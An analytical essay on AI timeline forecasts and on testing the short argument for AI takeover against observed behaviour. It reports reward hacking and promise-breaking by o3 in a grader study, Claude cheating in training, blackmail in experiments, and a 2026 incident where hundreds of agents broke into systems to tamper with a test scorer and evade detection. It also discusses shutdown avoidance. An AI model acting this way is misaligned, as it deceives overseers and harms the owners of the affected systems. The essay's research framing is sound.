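A straight-line forecast still depends on assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that the trend in time horizons probably exists because developers kept using exponentially more computation, so it would slow down if they stopped. Crox thinks companies can keep increasing computation at the recent pace only until about 2030. The forecast also depends on which doubling time is used. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time is four years away if the doubling time is 170 days, and about five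 years away if it is seven months.

The opposite approach is to model the causes of progress in detail. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 by a group now called the AI Futures Project, came with a model in which the doubling time itself might shrink as AI improved. A critic who writes as titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve and that it made the starting point almost irrelevant. The objection is easy to check. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take

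7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 70 months whether it starts at one minute or one hour. On METR's straight line, growing from one minute to one hour would take about 41 months.

The forecasters corrected some errors and have since revised their model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that their dates have become slightly earlier and that they feel somewhat more confident. When Yudkowsky objected to the original scenario's title, one of them replied that 2027 was roughly their single most likely year, not a confident prediction. A detailed model like this can represent possibilities that a trend line can't, such as AI starting to speed up AI research. But a decisive assumption can be hard to spot among its many harmless ones.

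### What works in other fields

In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 97 comparisons from 32 papers across forecasting in general. They found no paper in which the balance of evidence favored complexity. Where they could measure the difference, complex methods increased errors by 27 percent on average. However, they called a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand it. This definition is closer to fluency than to having few parameters, so a method that uses a lot of data could count as simple or complex.

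Complex methods did better in later contests. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series of mostly economic and business data, the winner combined a standard smoothing formula with a neural network and beat the main benchmark by nearly 10 percent. Methods that relied on machine learning alone did poorly. In the M5 competition of 2020, which used Walmart sales data, the winning machine learning method beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20 percent. But only about 1 in 13 teams beat that benchmark, so a typical complex entry did worse than the simple method.

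These results fit the theory of simple models. With thousands of series and known outcomes, a complex method can learn which patterns are real. Someone forecasting transformative AI has only one history to work from and no known outcome to test against, so the success of the M5 winners is little reason to trust a detailed model of it. Green and Armstrong's evidence seems more relevant, although it doesn't cover a technology that might speed up its own development.

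In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared forecasters rather than forecasting methods, analyzing more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts. Experts who explained most things through one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more easily. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field. Even the foxes were generally less accurate than statistical extrapolation.

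This finding counts against anyone whose view of AI rests on one short argument, such as "superintelligence means doom" or "new technology always turns out fine". But it is only an average, and people who bet early on the single idea that more computation would keep improving AI did better than most foxes.

### Separating the method from the conclusion

A forecast's method can be simple or complex, and its conclusion can be moderate or dramatic. Over the last few years, these two distinctions have not related to accuracy in the same way.

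| Method | Conclusion | Example | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Moderate | AI benchmark scores barely change | Wrong |
| Simple | Dramatic | METR's time horizon keeps doubling | About right or slightly too slow |
| Simple | Dramatic | AI goes from nearly useless to overpowering within months | Wrong |
| Complex | Moderate (within AI safety) | Biological anchors | Growth far too slow, date unresolved |
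| Complex | Dramatic | Davidson's model with Crox's inputs | Unresolved |

The last two rows come from closely related models, so complexity can't explain why the first of them forecast too late a date. With better inputs, much the same model gives a date that many people in the field now find plausible. The moderate conclusions have done worse as a group, which supports Yudkowsky. But people in AI safety chose most of these examples during a few years in which AI repeatedly beat expectations. If progress had stalled in 2023, the same table would make the dramatic forecasts look bad.

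People also disagree about how much the moderate forecasts affected decisions. Yudkowsky says that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. If so, the judges may have favored reassuring conclusions, or the reassuring essays may have been better. Someone familiar with the funder's decisions replied that most of its AI safety money seemed to target scenarios with earlier dates and higher risk than its published reports suggested. In that case, the reports constrained its grants less than critics assume.

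A funder could keep Shlegeris's well-informed audience and still guard against the selection that worries Yudkowsky by asking reviewers to judge a model's inputs before they learn what date or risk it produces. A specialist who saw only "algorithms become 30 percent more efficient each year" would have had to ask where the number came from, without knowing whether a higher one would make the conclusion sound extreme.

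## Testing the short case for AI takeover against observed AI behavior

How fast AI improves doesn't settle whether very capable systems would turn against people. The best-known argument that they would has only four steps:

1. AI systems that can do long and difficult work will pursue goals.
2. Training doesn't determine precisely what those goals are.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power.
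4. If systems much more capable than people tried to take power from them, people would lose.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument depends on all four steps, but it is short and easy to follow, so a preference for such arguments biases people toward alarm about AI takeover.

The first step is based on what companies are trying to build. A system that can finish a month-long project has to keep working toward the same result when something blocks it, which is most of what people mean by pursuing a goal. For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Someone who knew only that natural selection favors reproduction could hardly have predicted that people would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails.

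The third step is called instrumental convergence. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do better with more computers and money, and both would fail if someone switched them off. In a standard 2012 statement of the idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that because some things raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

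Critics concentrate on the middle steps. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei largely grants the fourth step. He imagines a data center holding the equivalent of a country of geniuses and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he disputes how likely it is to choose that.

### Useful for a goal, or actually pursued

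Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realization: power would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably try to get power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The short case depends on the last claim, but most arguments support only the first. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

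Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing in 2021. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could expect to do from there, given uncertainty about what it gets rewarded for:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V**(*s*) is the total reward from *s* onward if the agent acts as well as possible. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which they subtract because power should concern only the future. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. They prove, roughly, that states with more options give the agent more power under most ways of distributing rewards among states. Shutdown leaves no options, so avoiding it is usually the best policy.

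As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle in one of nine other states. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the most rewarding, continuing to run is the best choice in 90 percent of cases.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. With 91 of these and the same nine others, entering Dreamland is best in 91 percent of cases. Nobody would rely on a dangerous system to lock itself away for that reason, because it would probably value the 91 states about equally. Counting states therefore doesn't show that it would avoid shutdown either. The theorem describes what happens when someone shuffles an agent's rewards, but a trained agent acts on its particular goals.

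This is a good objection to treating the theorem as proof, but it is only partly reassuring, because companies don't choose goals at random. They train systems to finish long tasks, and a system that gives up whenever it lacks access to something will usually score worse. Thorstad also says that the claim that AI will pursue goals catastrophically is strong enough to need a strong argument. That is a sensible standard for believing the claim, but a much lower probability than belief requires can justify precautions against a permanent catastrophe.

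His evidence that real systems have better values is thin. He told GPT-4o, now an old model, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused for sensible reasons, so it could recognize what people would consider wrong. But a model can act differently on a long task with a score at the end than its answers in a conversation suggest.

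### A hundred goals instead of one

Amodei calls the usual argument for inevitable power-seeking a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that hides many assumptions. One of the most important, in his view, is that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He says practice has diverged from this "simple theoretical model". Models pick up many humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, instead of leaving it to reach the result by any means.

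Yudkowsky replied that the case never required the AI to have a single goal, and that people tell it that way because it is easier to explain. An AI that values both paperclips and staples has as much use for steel as one that values only paperclips, and so does one that values a hundred things. If it eventually has enough of ninety-nine of them, it will use its remaining resources for the hundredth.

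That answers only half of the objection, since Amodei also doubts that AI systems choose whatever means work best. Suppose someone asks a programming agent for a piece of software. If the agent looks for the actions most likely to produce it, it may notice that controlling more computers would help. But if training has given it the habits of a good programmer, it could understand the argument for taking over the world and still keep writing code, just as people can understand a clever argument for something they don't care about without acting on it.

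Amodei's critics answer that systems which search for effective means are more powerful, so someone will build them even if others don't. This may be true, but it is a different argument, because it depends on what companies choose to build rather than on what almost any capable system would do.

Amodei offers what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" version of the pessimistic case. He argues that models develop many strange behaviors for many reasons, that some of these behaviors will be coherent and persistent, and that some of the persistent ones will be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral principle to a horrifying extreme, or develop something like a paranoid personality. If training produced 1,000 strange behaviors, 5 percent of them persisted, and 2 percent of those were destructive, one behavior would be both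 persistent and destructive.

One critic dismissed this as an overly detailed story about how power-seeking might emerge. But Amodei's argument needs only one of his examples to be right. It is also easier to defend than the short case because it claims less. He thinks catastrophe is possible, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable.

### Could any observation count against it?

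In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the more basic objection that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with parables instead of testable predictions. The three have a stake in the answer, since they co-founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behavior is weak evidence of friendly motives, because companies train models until they act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could also suspect that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

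The cookie example works because people have long experience with coworkers and know that very few are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people. People also can't tell from friendly behavior whether a system is friendly or pretending, so "it is friendly" is no easier to refute than "it is pretending".

Barnett and colleagues have a stronger point about track records. Yudkowsky and Soares developed their arguments before today's language models existed. The critics say the two didn't predict that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and have since said that each new observation fits their theory. If the theory fits equally well whether such systems are easy or hard to make friendly, then observing either result doesn't support it.

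The two sides also interpret known misbehavior differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases, including models blackmailing people in experiments, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users excessively, and see them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these behaviors are recognizably human. That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it doesn't remove the danger, because human motives can be dangerous too, as Hitler's were.

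People can test some of the short case's claims before any takeover. The table compares the short case with a messier account, in which AI systems misbehave for many unrelated reasons, and with the view that training mostly works. Others might fill in some cells differently.

| Question | Short case | Messier account | Training mostly works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a system's serious failures serve a consistent aim? | Increasingly, as systems improve | Some do, many don't | No |
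| What if high scores conflict with what developers want? | It follows some aim of its own | It depends on the situation and the training | It does what developers want |
| When does it take access that nobody gave it? | Whenever that helps, whatever the task | In some situations, for various reasons | Rarely, and by mistake |

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, address the first question. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

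error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

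Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Errors became less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain some of this, since harder questions take longer, but even among answers to the same question, errors were much less consistent in the longer half, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

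They conclude that future failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Taken at face value, this favors the messier account over the short case for AI takeover.

However, the measure has little to do with goals. RobertM's blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that incoherence can be high even when a model makes hardly any errors. A model with a squared error of 100, half of it from variance, has an incoherence of 50 percent. A better model with a squared error of 1, of which 0.9 comes from variance, has an incoherence of 90 percent, although it is more reliable in every way. RobertM also notes that bias caused by a lack of ability isn't a sign of bad motives. The study leaves out models that deliberately hide their aims, as he also notes, and such a model could pass every one of these tests.

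One of the study's authors replied that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors have at least three causes, which need different remedies.

Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and that bias could dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Amodei expects models to become more coherent over long tasks as they improve. So the study supports the messier account of ordinary mistakes but provides almost no evidence about takeover, which would require a model that succeeds at something its developers didn't want.

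### Working for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models try to do what their developers intend or whatever the grader (the automated process that scores their work) rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims because they usually lead to the same actions, so the researchers created cases where they lead to different ones.

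Researchers further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignores the grader, the two copies should behave alike or follow the leadership's preference.

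Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
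| Later | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. The later version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and still sided with the grader.

The same tendency appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The method also identified the right authority when tested on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please one.

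This evidence is limited because o3 dates from 2025, the tests covered only coding, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Companies also give models safety training before releasing them, although Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough.

The result supports the second step of the short case, because training for capability gave the model an aim that its developers hadn't intended. It also counts against the idea that misbehavior is mostly noise. But the aim was predictable, since reward is the most obvious aim for a model trained on rewards. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that earns it to protect some other goal. The short case is most worrying if the second kind of model is common, and the result isn't evidence for or against that.

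It also weakens one of Barnett and colleagues' arguments. They expect companies to make AI safe by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them, as happened with cars and planes. They also argue that systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power as this happens. This approach has worked for many problems, but if a model learns only what each grader checks for, fixing the visible failures could improve its test results without changing its aim.

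### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a different kind of evidence because it was not an experiment on motives. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers one week of it. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, about 1,200 agents were helping one another cheat on a test of hacking skills, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

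The most common goal in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others sought solutions to particular tasks, or shared resources that would help them all. They had found a general way to cheat within hours, but they mistakenly expected the scorer to fail them if the cheating was obvious. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

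This supports the third step of the short case on a small scale. The agents had the unimportant goal of getting a good score, and that was enough to lead hundreds of them to seek access to another company's systems without anyone giving them a desire for power.

Other details fit the messier account better. Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. At least one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. METR estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which may have pushed agents toward cheating. Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score so that others could learn about the scorer. Instrumental convergence is usually taken to include self-preservation, so this behavior is hard for a simple version of the theory to explain. A defender could say that those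 agents valued the group's success, but Barnett and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning, which counts both self-preservation and self-sacrifice as confirmation.

The incident doesn't test the fourth step, because the agents weren't trying to take control permanently. People did keep control, since OpenAI deactivated the main model afterward.

Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. Commenting on the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader agreed about the general pattern but admitted they hadn't predicted details such as the agents' reasoning. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory when it was less likely under rival theories. Suppose someone considered the three accounts in the table equally likely,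 and put the chance of such an incident by 2026 at 60 percent if the short case is right, 40 percent if the messier account is right and 5 percent if training mostly works. After the incident, their probabilities for the three accounts should be 57, 38 and 5 percent. The incident would nearly eliminate the view that training mostly works, but only slightly favor the short case over the messier one.

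The evidence about motives is also incomplete. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and they relied heavily on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts. In at least one case, one of those models failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. So the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less secure than the finding that they cared about the scorer.

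A better test would give otherwise identical agents many different goals, some scored and some not, in a sealed environment where extra access would help with all of them. If the agents seek access whatever the goal, that favors the short case. If they do so mainly when the goal is scored, training has probably taught them something narrower than seeking access for any goal.

### Whether the critics missed the messier risks

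Paul Christiano reaches the short case's conclusion with a different argument. He has long warned of a substantial risk of AI takeover, and did so again in November 2026. He worries that training rewards AI systems for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning is a forecast rather than an observation, so it doesn't favor either account, but his reasoning combines them. A system that cares only about its score might start by cheating in small, messy ways, and it would also have a reason to take control of whatever determines the score.

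Amodei warned of this kind of risk in January. He said training is so complicated that it probably contains a vast number of "traps", which lead models into bad behavior and may become obvious only in retrospect. In Anthropic's training environments, for example, Claude cheated on tasks despite instructions not to, then seemed to conclude that it was a bad person and began misbehaving in other ways. Telling it that cheating was allowed solved the problem. A hacking test full of impossible tasks looks like another trap.

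Eight months before the break-in, Barnett and colleagues also named two messier risks, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), among the most plausible future dangers. They expected the usual cycle of testing and repair to keep such problems small, which may have been a mistake.

Thorstad's position has held up less well against the evidence. He accepts that developers may reward the wrong thing, and describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any dry ones. But he suggests that language models are much less likely to exploit such mistakes because they understand what people mean. The later version of o3, however, apparently understood its promise and broke it anyway. His main claim still stands, since none of the 2026 results involves an AI that tried to disempower humanity.

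So these critics mostly saw the messier risks, but two of the three probably underestimated them. The greater danger may be how other people use their criticism. An official who hears that the short case is unproven could easily conclude that there is little to worry about, even though Amodei rejects the short case and still considers the danger from AI existential. Supporters of the short case who watch only for a system with a hidden plan may overlook serious accidents, or a gradual loss of human influence that needs no such plan.

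In January, Amodei wrote that much stronger government action would depend on more evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", specific enough to write rules about. By 30 September, Chris Painter, METR's president, was testifying about the break-in before a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The incident is concrete enough to justify rules about isolating and monitoring agents, which would make sense on either account of misalignment. It is much weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the justification for a ban depends far more on whether the short case is right.
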